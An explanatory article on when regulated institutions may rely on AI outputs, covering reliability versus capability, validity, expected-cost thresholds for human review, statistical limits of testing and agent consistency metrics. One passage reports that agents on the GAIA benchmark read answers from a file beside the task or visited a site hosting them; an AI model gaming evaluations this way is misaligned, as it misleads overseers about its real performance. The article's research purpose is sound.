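# When institutions may rely on AI outputs under supervision

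## What is the difference between what an AI system can do and whether an institution may rely on it?

Hospitals, banks, courts, law firms and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to summarise records, forecast events, rank applicants and draft documents. These institutions are supervised, meaning that each answers to a regulator, a court or a professional body for how it makes decisions. Before acting on an AI output, such an institution has to ask how good the system is, what it will use the output for, who will check the output, what happens if it is wrong and who will answer for the mistake. Depending on the answers, the institution may have good reason to reject a very accurate system or to rely on a mediocre one.

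A system's *capability* is what it can do on a task, which developers usually measure by its success on tests. Its *reliability* is how consistently and predictably it performs across repeated runs, changed inputs and real conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts: whether the system behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes when conditions change, whether its confidence tracks its success, and how much harm its failures do. The paper treats all four as independent of raw capability, and in its tests of 15 models, recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Two systems can have the same average success rate even if one always fails on the same recognisable tasks and the other fails at random, but an institution can plan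 around only the predictable failures.

*Reliance* means acting on an output. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude towards the system as a whole. Neither requires the other. A clerk with a long queue may follow a recommendation from software she distrusts, and a bank that refuses a loan because of a credit score relies on that score, whatever its staff think of the model.

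The last pair of terms concerns the use. The *context of use* is the particular question, setting, population and decision for which an institution uses an output. The *conditions of reliance* are the evidence, limits, checks and assigned responsibility that must be in place before it acts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, shows why context matters in a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It works through two invented cases:

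- Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants a model to pick out low-risk participants and send them home. The model alone would decide, and a mistake could leave someone far from treatment, so the FDA rates the model risk as high.
- Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system checks from images how full each one is. A wrong volume also has serious consequences, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from every batch. That lowers the model's influence on the decision, and the FDA rates the risk as medium.

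The FDA reaches both ratings without an accuracy figure for either model. It writes that model risk is "not risk intrinsic to the model". The FDA and its European counterpart have since made a clear context of use a shared principle, in the EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026).

### Two meanings of supervision, and four combinations

"Supervision" can mean that a person checks outputs. Schoeffer and colleagues call that person the human-in-the-loop, a decision-maker who can override the system's recommendations. It can also mean that a regulator oversees the institution. A regulator sets conditions, examines evidence and can forbid a use, but rarely sees individual outputs. In August 2026, the FDA proposed to evaluate generative AI medical devices in the form people will use, rather than the underlying model alone (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback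 on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It would grade their risk by how much they do unaided, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by how severe the consequences could be. A regulator may require that a person check outputs, but having someone do so does not show that the institution has met the regulator's other conditions.

Capability and permission can vary separately. In the simplest case, a system is both capable and permitted. For example, a public agency lets software route incoming letters to the right department. The software rarely makes mistakes, misdirected letters soon come back, and no rule prohibits its use.

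A system can also be capable of a task before an institution is permitted to rely on it. A bank's new credit model may beat the old one in every test, but under its own rules the bank can't use the model until an independent team has examined it.

An institution might permit an error-prone system, such as one that writes clinical summaries, if people check its output. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, cite an evaluation of 100 emergency-department visits in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, put invented material into 42% of its summaries and left clinically relevant information out of 47%, although the average potential harm was low. A hospital could still accept first drafts from such a system if a clinician corrects each one against the record. How well this works depends on how well the reviewer can tell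 correct outputs from incorrect ones, and in experiments reviewers often do this poorly. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, a system gets 7 of 10 recommendations right. A reviewer who overrides only the three wrong ones raises the final score to 10, one who accepts everything leaves it at 7, and one who overrides everything lowers it to 3.

Emotion recognition at work is an example of a use for which AI systems are neither capable nor permitted. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer the emotions of employees or students from biometric data such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites the scientific limitations of such systems, but the ban has no exception for accurate ones, so it would still apply if the science improved.

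### From output to claim to action

An output is a number, a label or a piece of text. Before an institution can use it, someone has to interpret it as a claim about the world. The institution then acts on that claim. Mukundan and colleagues argue that the interpretation and the action each need their own justification, and they use a hiring model to show why.

Suppose a model accurately predicts how long employees stay in a job. It gives an applicant a low score (the output), a manager reads the score as a sign of poor diligence (the claim), and the employer rejects the applicant (the action). Accurate prediction does not justify the claim, because how long people stay depends on working conditions and on what other jobs are available. It does not justify the rejection either, because the employer would need evidence that excluding low scorers improves recruitment. Its tests cover only people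 it hired under the old process, so it does not know how the applicants it turned away would have done.

Even a prediction that an applicant will probably leave within a year applies a pattern found in other people to one person, who may differ from them in ways the records do not show. More records of the same kind may not help, because when two explanations predict the same observations, we cannot tell which is right by collecting more of them. For example, a rise in recorded cases during an epidemic may mean that there are more infections or that testing now finds a larger share of them.

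An employer might reply that it needs only the forecast, not the reason behind it. Mukundan and colleagues accept much of this. A symptom supports a diagnosis without causing the disease, and an association can be useful for forecasting even if it explains nothing. But an employer who argues this way has to stop appealing to diligence, defend the decision on retention alone, and explain why expected retention is a relevant and permissible ground for refusing someone a job. Going back to interviews would not remove this burden, since interviews need validation too.

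Their contrasting example is diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The condition has a clinical definition, and its signs are visible in photographs of the back of the eye. In a 2016 study using existing photographs, a system did well both at flagging patients who needed referral and at clearing those who did not, measured against the judgment of ophthalmologists. Unlike in the hiring example, the evidence supports the claim, which is that the system can detect the condition. That claim stays close to the system's output, and it is backed by both the measured accuracy and a medical account of what the photographs show. The evidence does not yet support letting the system guide referral or treatment in a given clinic, where image quality may be worse, the patients may be different and important clinical context may be missing. The clinic would first have to test the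 system prospectively, on its own patients and within its own workflow.

### Three kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a result. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains, in a summary of the psychological literature, that validity does not belong to the test itself, so the same score can be valid for one purpose but not for another. *Measure*, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the same three kinds of validity as Mukundan and colleagues.

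**Construct validity** asks whether a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) explains that an evaluator can directly observe accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions but can only infer "mathematical reasoning" from indicators. The hiring model lacks construct validity when its retention score is used as a measure of diligence. NIST warns about such proxies and lists hireability and honesty among the qualities developers try to measure with them.

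**Internal validity** asks whether something else explains the result within the setting studied. In a trial, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) puts it, the question is whether access to AI caused the difference. Mukundan and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any relationship that an institution asserts on the strength of its data. Their example is a university that predicts performance (Y) from test scores (X₁) and leaves out the quality of schooling (X₂). Suppose the full relationship is

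Y = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + ε,

where ε is random error. A model that omits schooling will give test scores a weight b₁ in place of β₁, and the gap between them is

b₁ − β₁ = β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁).

If better schooling is associated with higher test scores (a positive covariance) and also improves performance at university (a positive β₂), the gap is positive, and the model's estimate of the effect of test scores includes part of the effect of schooling. The model may still predict well, but a university that interprets a low score as a limited capacity to learn penalizes applicants for having had poor schooling.

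**External validity** is the extent to which a finding carries over to other people, places, times and ways of working. Mukundan and colleagues cite a preregistered study, published in 2026, of 1,298 people working through ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when researchers tested them alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group with its usual resources. Testing the models alone could not have revealed that some users gave incomplete information, that the models misread some of what users told them, or that users did not always follow good advice.

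### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues propose a document called a Validity Case to turn these questions into something a regulator could enforce. For each claim that affects people, the institution would state the claim, show that its data support the claim's meaning, set out what could undermine it, and explain why the evidence applies to its own population and workflow. It would also state how much reliance the evidence justifies, who responds to challenges, and which changes, such as a new model or a new patient group, require a fresh assessment. The supplier would provide evidence of what the system can do and where it is weak, the institution would justify the local use, and a designated assessor would judge whether the evidence supports that use. The assessor would set the standard according to the claim, the severity of errors, whether they can be reversed, and the available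 alternatives, instead of applying a universal accuracy threshold.

What distinguishes the proposal from ordinary documentation is that each finding has a consequence.

| What the assessor finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning or measure | The institution reformulates or withdraws it before relying on it |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence falls short | The institution gathers evidence, narrows the use or holds off |
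| The evidence supports a limited use | The institution may make that use only, under monitoring and subject to other law |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or a key assumption fails | The institution suspends the affected use, finds out how far the fault reaches and reconsiders past decisions |

In the hiring example, the employer would have to remove the diligence claim everywhere, including from managers' guidance and from the reasons it gives applicants. It could not reject applicants automatically until it had evidence covering both the people who actually apply and the effects of the policy. This is still a proposal, and it acknowledges that it needs empirical evaluation, that a completed template gives no assurance by itself, and that nobody yet knows whether different assessors would reach consistent conclusions.

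### How often, how bad, how likely to be caught

Deciding whether an institution may rely on an AI system requires knowing how severe the harm from a failure would be, how probable it is, and how easily someone could detect it. The FDA advises drug companies to consider the first two, and notes that some risk-management tools add the third. An institution can combine the three into an expected harm only after it knows each of them.

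A system's error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong for a stated task, population and standard of correctness. It doesn't measure how bad the failures are, since a sorting mistake and a deleted database each count as one error. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep their safety score out of their overall reliability average, because a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look excellent on average.

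The chance of catching a failure is the easiest of the three to misjudge, because a detection rate applies only to one kind of error under one review procedure. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, imagines a legal research tool whose reviewers catch 99% of fabricated citations. Suppose the tool also omits a controlling case, one that the court must follow, on 20% of requests. Nothing in the draft reveals the omission, and reviewers are not required to run a new search. A fifth of the finished memos are then defective, even though reviewers still catch 99% of fabricated citations.

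Reynolds also constructs hypothetical figures for an Ontario employment-law firm that will tolerate defects in at most 3% of finished memos. Of 200 AI-drafted memos about termination clauses, 38 (19%) are defective before lawyers review them and one (0.5%) is defective afterwards. Of 200 about how much notice an employer owes a dismissed worker, 52 (26%) are defective before review and 18 (9%) afterwards. The defect rates before review differ only moderately, but review removes about 97% of the defects from the termination memos and about 65% from the notice memos. These figures support using reviewed drafts for termination clauses, with that version of the software and that review procedure, but not for notice periods.

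## When is an error rate low enough to rely on?

The imagined Ontario law firm would tolerate defects in 3% of its finished memos, but the example gives no reason for choosing 3% over 1% or 10%. Regulators often give no figure at all. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many uses in medicine, education and public services, to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", but doesn't define that level. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, argue that a single threshold could not work across such different uses. They expect the EU's technical standards to cover how suppliers measure and document accuracy, but to leave the choice of threshold largely to the suppliers.

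Whether an error rate is low enough depends on how much harm an error would do, what it would take to catch one, and what the institution would do without the system. The rate itself depends on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 clinical notes by three AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the record. The share of notes flagged as faulty ranged from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. An institution deciding whether to rely on a system needs to know how often the system makes errors that would cause a loss the institution cares about.

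### Three policies and their expected costs

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to extract the terms of business loans from contracts. It can use the outputs unreviewed, have someone review every output, or have a person do the task alone. To compare these policies, the bank can work out the expected cost of each, which is the average cost per case over many cases. It needs four quantities:

- *e*, the error rate, here 2%
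- *L*, the loss from each uncaught error, here $5,000
- *r*, the cost of reviewing one output, here $20
- *d*, the detection rate, here 60%

A person working alone costs $60 a case and gets 3% of cases wrong.

| Policy | Expected cost per case | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Use the output unreviewed | eL | 2% × $5,000 = $100 |
| Review every output | r + e(1 − d)L | $20 + 2% × 40% × $5,000 = $60 |
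| Have a person do the task alone | labour + human error rate × L | $60 + 3% × $5,000 = $210 |

Review is the cheapest policy here. The bank spends $20 a case on it and avoids $60 of losses.

Much depends on how the effort of checking compares with that of doing the work. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI tools on six document tasks from financial services and concluded that a tool can pay for itself even under full review if checking takes much less effort than producing, as in extracting fields from a document, but not if checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding, as in work that calls for judgment. On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that a workflow with full review therefore can't be more than about 3.7 times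 as fast as the expert, however good the model is.

### When review costs more than it saves

Review saves edL per case and costs r. The two are equal when

e = r / (dL) = $20 / (60% × $5,000) ≈ 0.67%.

Below this error rate, review costs more than it saves. At 0.5%, for instance, unreviewed use costs $25 a case and review costs $30.

Factories have used a version of this rule for decades. Baudin (2017) describes the criterion that the quality-control theorist W. Edwards Deming published in 1986. Under it, a factory should inspect every piece if the share of defective pieces is higher than the cost of inspecting one piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. Deming's formula is the bank's with a detection rate of 100%, and it would put the bank's threshold at 0.4%.

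Because d is in the denominator, worse reviewers raise the threshold. If the bank's reviewers caught only 20% of errors, the threshold would be 2%, and the bank would gain nothing by reviewing a system that is wrong 2% of the time. The higher threshold would not make the unreviewed outputs any safer, so the bank should look for a better way to check them.

Catching an error helps only if someone then corrects it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) models these two steps separately in a simulation of the US food-benefits programme, where AI flags possible payment errors and a person tries to fix them. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, only 64% of the detectable errors are fixed. When the simulated agencies combined AI with ordinary review, failed corrections did more damage than missed flags, because flagged cases got no second look while unflagged ones could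 still get an ordinary review.

So far the review has been a fixed procedure, but reviewers can also choose how long to check. Lijo models a reviewer who takes an average of five minutes to find an existing error and ten to repair it, when a missed error would take up 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile at error rates above about 0.85%. A reviewer who knows the true error rate and minimises total time will check for longer when the system is worse, and will always let through errors in about 0.85% of cases. A more accurate system therefore saves time but doesn't reduce the share of errors that get through, until it is accurate enough to use unchecked. This result depends on an assumption about how quickly reviewers find errors, and under other assumptions it holds only approximately or fails.

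In the same model, a reviewer who thinks a poor system is ten times as accurate as it is saves about 12 minutes of work per task, but the extra errors lead to a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who underestimates the system by the same factor loses only about seven minutes. Lijo tested the effect of misjudging the error rate on an AI reviewer checking financial figures. When the reviewer was told that 3% of drafts contained an error but the true share was 30%, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. It let none through when it was told the true rate.

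Reviewers can also make things worse through false overrides. Suppose the bank's reviewers replace 1% of correct outputs with wrong ones, at the same $5,000 loss. This adds

98% × 1% × $5,000 = $49

to the cost of each case. Review now costs $109, and unreviewed use, at $100, becomes the better choice. If f is the false override rate, the threshold becomes

e = (r + fL) / ((d + f)L) ≈ 2.3%.

With the same 1% rate of false overrides, review becomes cheaper again once an uncaught error costs more than about $9,100. But if reviewers wrongly override more than about 1.2% of correct outputs, they introduce more errors than they remove, and review becomes harder to justify as errors become more costly. A bank can't tell which of these situations it is in if it measures only the errors its reviewers catch and not the ones they introduce.

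### What the average hides

A single error rate combines different kinds of mistakes and can be badly misleading when the condition is rare. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's mammography system with the first human reader on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The system flagged 54.1% of the cancers (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer (its specificity). The first readers flagged 43.7% and correctly cleared 95.2%. The study's detection rates imply about 172 cancers per 10,000 women, which gives the following results.

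| Per 10,000 women | AI system | First reader | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 93 | 75 | 0 |
| Cancers missed | 79 | 97 | 172 |
| False alarms | 560 | 472 | 0 |
| Overall error rate | 6.4% | 5.7% | 1.7% |

When the condition being screened for is rare, flagging nobody can give the lowest overall error rate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate, and point out that melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

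The chance that a flag is correct also depends on the base rate. About one in seven of the women the system flags has cancer. If a clinic used the system in a population where cancer was a tenth as common, and the system's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about one in 60 flagged women would have cancer.

To choose between the system and the first reader, a screening service has to replace eL with two terms:

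expected cost = P(miss) × cost of a miss + P(false alarm) × cost of a false alarm.

The system finds 18 more cancers per 10,000 women than the first reader and raises 88 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if a missed cancer is at least five times as bad as a false alarm. False alarms cause anxiety and can lead to unnecessary and invasive procedures (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Most people would probably still put the ratio well above five, but that is a judgment about harm and cannot be derived from the accuracy data. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) inferred such a ratio from the treatment recommendations of radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists treated a missed finding as only about twice as bad as a false alarm.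 At that ratio, the first reader would be the better choice for mammography.

Expected cost also puts reversible and irreversible harm on the same scale. A 2% chance of losing $5,000 and a 1-in-50,000 chance of losing $5 million both cost $100 on average. An agency that wrongly stops someone's benefits can pay the arrears later, but it can't undo an eviction caused by the missed payments. Appeals and later audits can limit the loss from a reversible error by catching it sooner, but only a check before the output takes effect can prevent irreversible harm. An institution may therefore reasonably cap the chance of irreversible harm first, then compare average costs only among the policies that stay under the cap.

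Finally, the same average error rate can come from errors that occur one at a time or all together. At a 2% error rate, the bank should expect 200 errors in 10,000 contracts. If many clerks make them independently, the total will usually be between about 170 and 230. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance that a software update makes the system misread a standard clause in every contract. The expected cost is still $100 a case, but the bank will lose either nothing or $50 million. One advantage of a shared fault is that the bank can trace and correct all the affected cases together once somebody finds it.

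The problem grows when many institutions use the same system. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) explains that their errors are then perfectly correlated, so someone wrongly refused by one bank can't count on a different judgment from the next. Buying from different suppliers only partly helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Errors coincided more among more accurate models.

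Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of the agreement between models presumably reflects real differences between applicants, so not all of these exclusions are mistakes. But a firm that tests only its own model will not see the pattern. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found similar correlations in simulated financial markets and proposes that regulators audit correlations across deployed models as well as testing each model separately.

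### Is it enough to beat the human?

Many people would simply ask whether the system makes fewer mistakes than the person it replaces. There is a good case for this, because institutions already accept human error, and holding a machine to a higher standard does not help the people harmed by that error. If the bank kept its staff working without the system, it would make 100 more errors in every 10,000 cases and spend $600,000 on labour. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that performing at least as well as a human in the same situation is the most workable standard for regulators. Society already accepts that level of performance, and professional peers can judge whether a system has met it, even though most human activities have no agreed performance measure.

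One difficulty is deciding which human to compare the system with. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether it should be the average performer or the best, and show that the answer depends on the system's role. A melanoma detector that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should do better than dermatologists, but one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might be useful at a lower standard.

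A deeper problem is that the test compares only two of the bank's three policies. Unreviewed use costs $100 and a person alone costs $210, so the system passes. But if reviewers make no false overrides, reviewed use costs only $60. Comparing review only with a person working alone can also mislead. With false overrides, review costs $109, which is well below $210 but still more than the $100 for unreviewed use. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this by using the better of the human alone and the AI alone as their baseline. A human and an AI system working together must beat that baseline to show that the combination adds something.

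*READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human–AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an algorithm published in 2019. The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

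Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case if a radiologist's reading costs $10. The algorithm should decide almost all of them if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to about half, and in most of those they should work without seeing the algorithm's prediction.

Breast screening gives the opposite result. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, with 44% less reading work and no significant rise in false positives. Anyone who proposes removing the radiologists therefore has to show that AI alone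 does better than radiologists with AI support, because beating standard reading would no longer show that removing them is an improvement. Institutions have to test, for each task, whether a human with AI support is the right comparator.

A system that beats every alternative on average may still leave some people worse off. Suppose staff wrongly reject 3% of applicants in every group, while a new system wrongly rejects 10% of a group that makes up a tenth of applicants and about 1.1% of everyone else. The system's overall error rate is only 2%, but the smaller group's risk has more than tripled. The AI Act helps expose such cases by requiring suppliers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for the relevant groups.

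The institution may also bear only part of the loss from an error. If the bank bears $1,000 of each $5,000 loss and its customers bear the rest, unreviewed use costs the bank $20 a case and review costs it $28. The bank saves money by skipping review, although review would cut the total cost to everyone from $100 to $60 a case. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, find the same conflict inside institutions. A worker who bears the effort of checking but only part of the loss may rationally stop checking, even without bias or misplaced trust. In their model, a small difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can determine whether the worker reviews carefully or not at all.

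All these calculations need a value for L, and some losses have no agreed dollar value. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that any fixed weighting of errors in melanoma detection assumes that a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of the health system, which many people dispute. An institution can partly avoid the problem by calculating the value of L at which its decision would change. In the bank's example without false overrides, review is worthwhile if an uncaught error costs more than $1,667, so people who disagree about whether the true figure is $5,000 or $5 million can still agree to review.

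Lijo compares the time saved with the time spent correcting errors for an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Those who also received a short introduction to prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than consultants without AI, but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. Using the model saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

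Break-even prices will not persuade someone who refuses to trade lives against working time at any rate, or who would object to the system whatever its outcomes. But a hospital with too few radiologists can't avoid trading lives against working time, because it has to choose which images they read.

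## How much testing supports an error rate, and how long does it stay true?

In the loan example, the bank knew that its AI system got 2% of contracts wrong. A real bank would have only an estimate, based on contracts that somebody had checked. If it checked 250 and found five errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.6% (the 95% confidence interval). That range includes 2.3%, the rate above which review paid for itself when reviewers sometimes overrode correct outputs, so the bank couldn't tell from this test whether to review. To narrow the range to between 1.7% and 2.3%, it would have to check about 10,000 contracts.

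### What a clean record supports

Suppose the test finds no errors at all. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n correct outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible, a statistician sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Utah chose 250 doctor-reviewed cases per class of medicine as the first stage of a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions. If the system makes no errors in 250 cases, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1.2%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. One error would raise the bound to about 1.9%.

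| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 50,000 | about 150,000 |

These figures assume that each case is drawn independently from the work the institution will do. Suppose the 250 cases come from 25 clinics, ten from each, and failures within a clinic tend to occur together (a correlation of 0.2). Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. The 250 cases carry about as much information as 89 independent ones, and the bound rises to 3.4%. AI benchmarks have the same weakness. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, describes a suite of about 230 tasks that come from only about 80 families.

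A test that finds no errors can also miss a high error rate in a group it barely covered. If a tenth of applicants belong to one group, 250 cases include about 25 of them, and finding no errors among 25 people rules out only error rates above 11%.

A supplier can get an error-free test result by running enough tests. A system with a true error rate of 1% has about an 8% chance of making no mistakes in 250 cases. If the supplier tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one makes no mistakes is about 57%. An institution that sees only the best result will badly overestimate the system's reliability, so it should ask how many tests the supplier ran, and preferably run its own test on a version it chose beforehand.

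### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) examines the limits of testing for flight-control software, which was supposed to fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They showed that if a program has run for t hours without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Fixing a fault may introduce another, so a cautious assessor has to treat the repaired program as a new one. They also considered other kinds of evidence, including the quality of the development process and formal proof, and concluded that none of them could then justify confidence in such a low failure rate.

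Kalra and Paddock (2016) did a similar calculation for autonomous cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the fleet's death rate to within 20%, the same cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

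Few uses in a bank or a law firm need such low rates, and a large institution could check 3,000 cases. But an agency that handled 10,000 cases a year would need 15 years of perfect results to show that the system causes irreversible harm in no more than 1 case in 50,000. It would do better to restrict the system, for instance by not letting it stop payments, than to try to prove by testing that it will never stop one wrongly.

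### What counts as correct

A test needs an answer key, and for much professional work the key is another professional's opinion. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore et al., 2015) compared 115 American pathologists with a panel of three experts. The pathologists matched the panel's agreed diagnosis 75% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. The three experts, working independently, had all agreed on only 75% of the cases.

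Suppose a system gives the wrong yes-or-no answer in 2% of cases and the expert who marks it is wrong in 5%. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

2% × 95% + 5% × 98% = 6.8%.

The measured error rate would be more than three times the true one. Shared mistakes make the measured rate too low. If the system had learned from this expert and made exactly the same mistakes, its measured error rate would be zero and its true rate 5%. An institution can reduce the problem by using several independent experts and, where it can, checking against later events, such as whether the patient turned out to have cancer. For questions like how much notice an employer owes a dismissed worker, there may be nothing better than the considered opinion of legal experts, and the institution should then report the result as agreement with them.

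Benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, also have faulty answer keys. τ-bench simulates a customer-service desk where an agent issues refunds and changes bookings. Of its 50 airline tasks, 24 contained errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues excluded those tasks, measured accuracy rose substantially. The same team found that agents tested on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for a general assistant, could read the correct answers in a file stored beside the task, and in many cases had gone straight to a website that hosted the answers. The team has since blocked access to both.

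### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Rabanser and colleagues measure their four parts of reliability with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats or tool interfaces change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
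| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a combined measure called the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent keeps to its rules, and how severe its violations are |

The researchers tested models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted GAIA's 165 tasks and the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded every task in five ways, injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was. A language model judged the safety violations.

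If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Over five runs, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. *New Paper*, a preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, but it used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. The researchers corrected the formula after four readers pointed out the mistake, so that range is out of date. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which uses the corrected formula, scores run from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent succeeds on only 17% of tasks but scores 0.80 because it fails so consistently.

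Consistency explains why two common ways of reporting success can be so far apart. *Pass@k* is the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, and *pass^k* is the chance of succeeding in all k. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@k, with k = 5) but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times (pass^k). If it instead always succeeded on four-fifths of the tasks and always failed on the rest, both figures would average 80% across the tasks. Real agents fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always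 failed on about a third and had mixed results on the others. A programmer who can recognise working code may care only about pass@k. A benefits office that gets the same question from thousands of people needs pass^k, since each person receives one answer and can't choose the best of five.

The Princeton team found that agents capable of solving a task often did not solve it on every attempt, even with the usual source of randomness turned off where the model allowed it. Across attempts, the agents tended to choose similar actions but in a different order, which complicates an audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a problem. Most agents performed well when tools failed, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the request. Recent models were better calibrated and broke rules less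 often, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations.

Overall, reliability improved much less than accuracy did, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among the newest models in the tracker, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The tracker doesn't yet include models released since, such as GPT-6 Astra.

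Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons why their finding might be wrong. First, their choice of metrics is partly subjective. Second, high enough accuracy might make reliability unimportant, though they think autonomous work with high stakes would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. Third, reliability may be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy, since a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They reject this extrapolation because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

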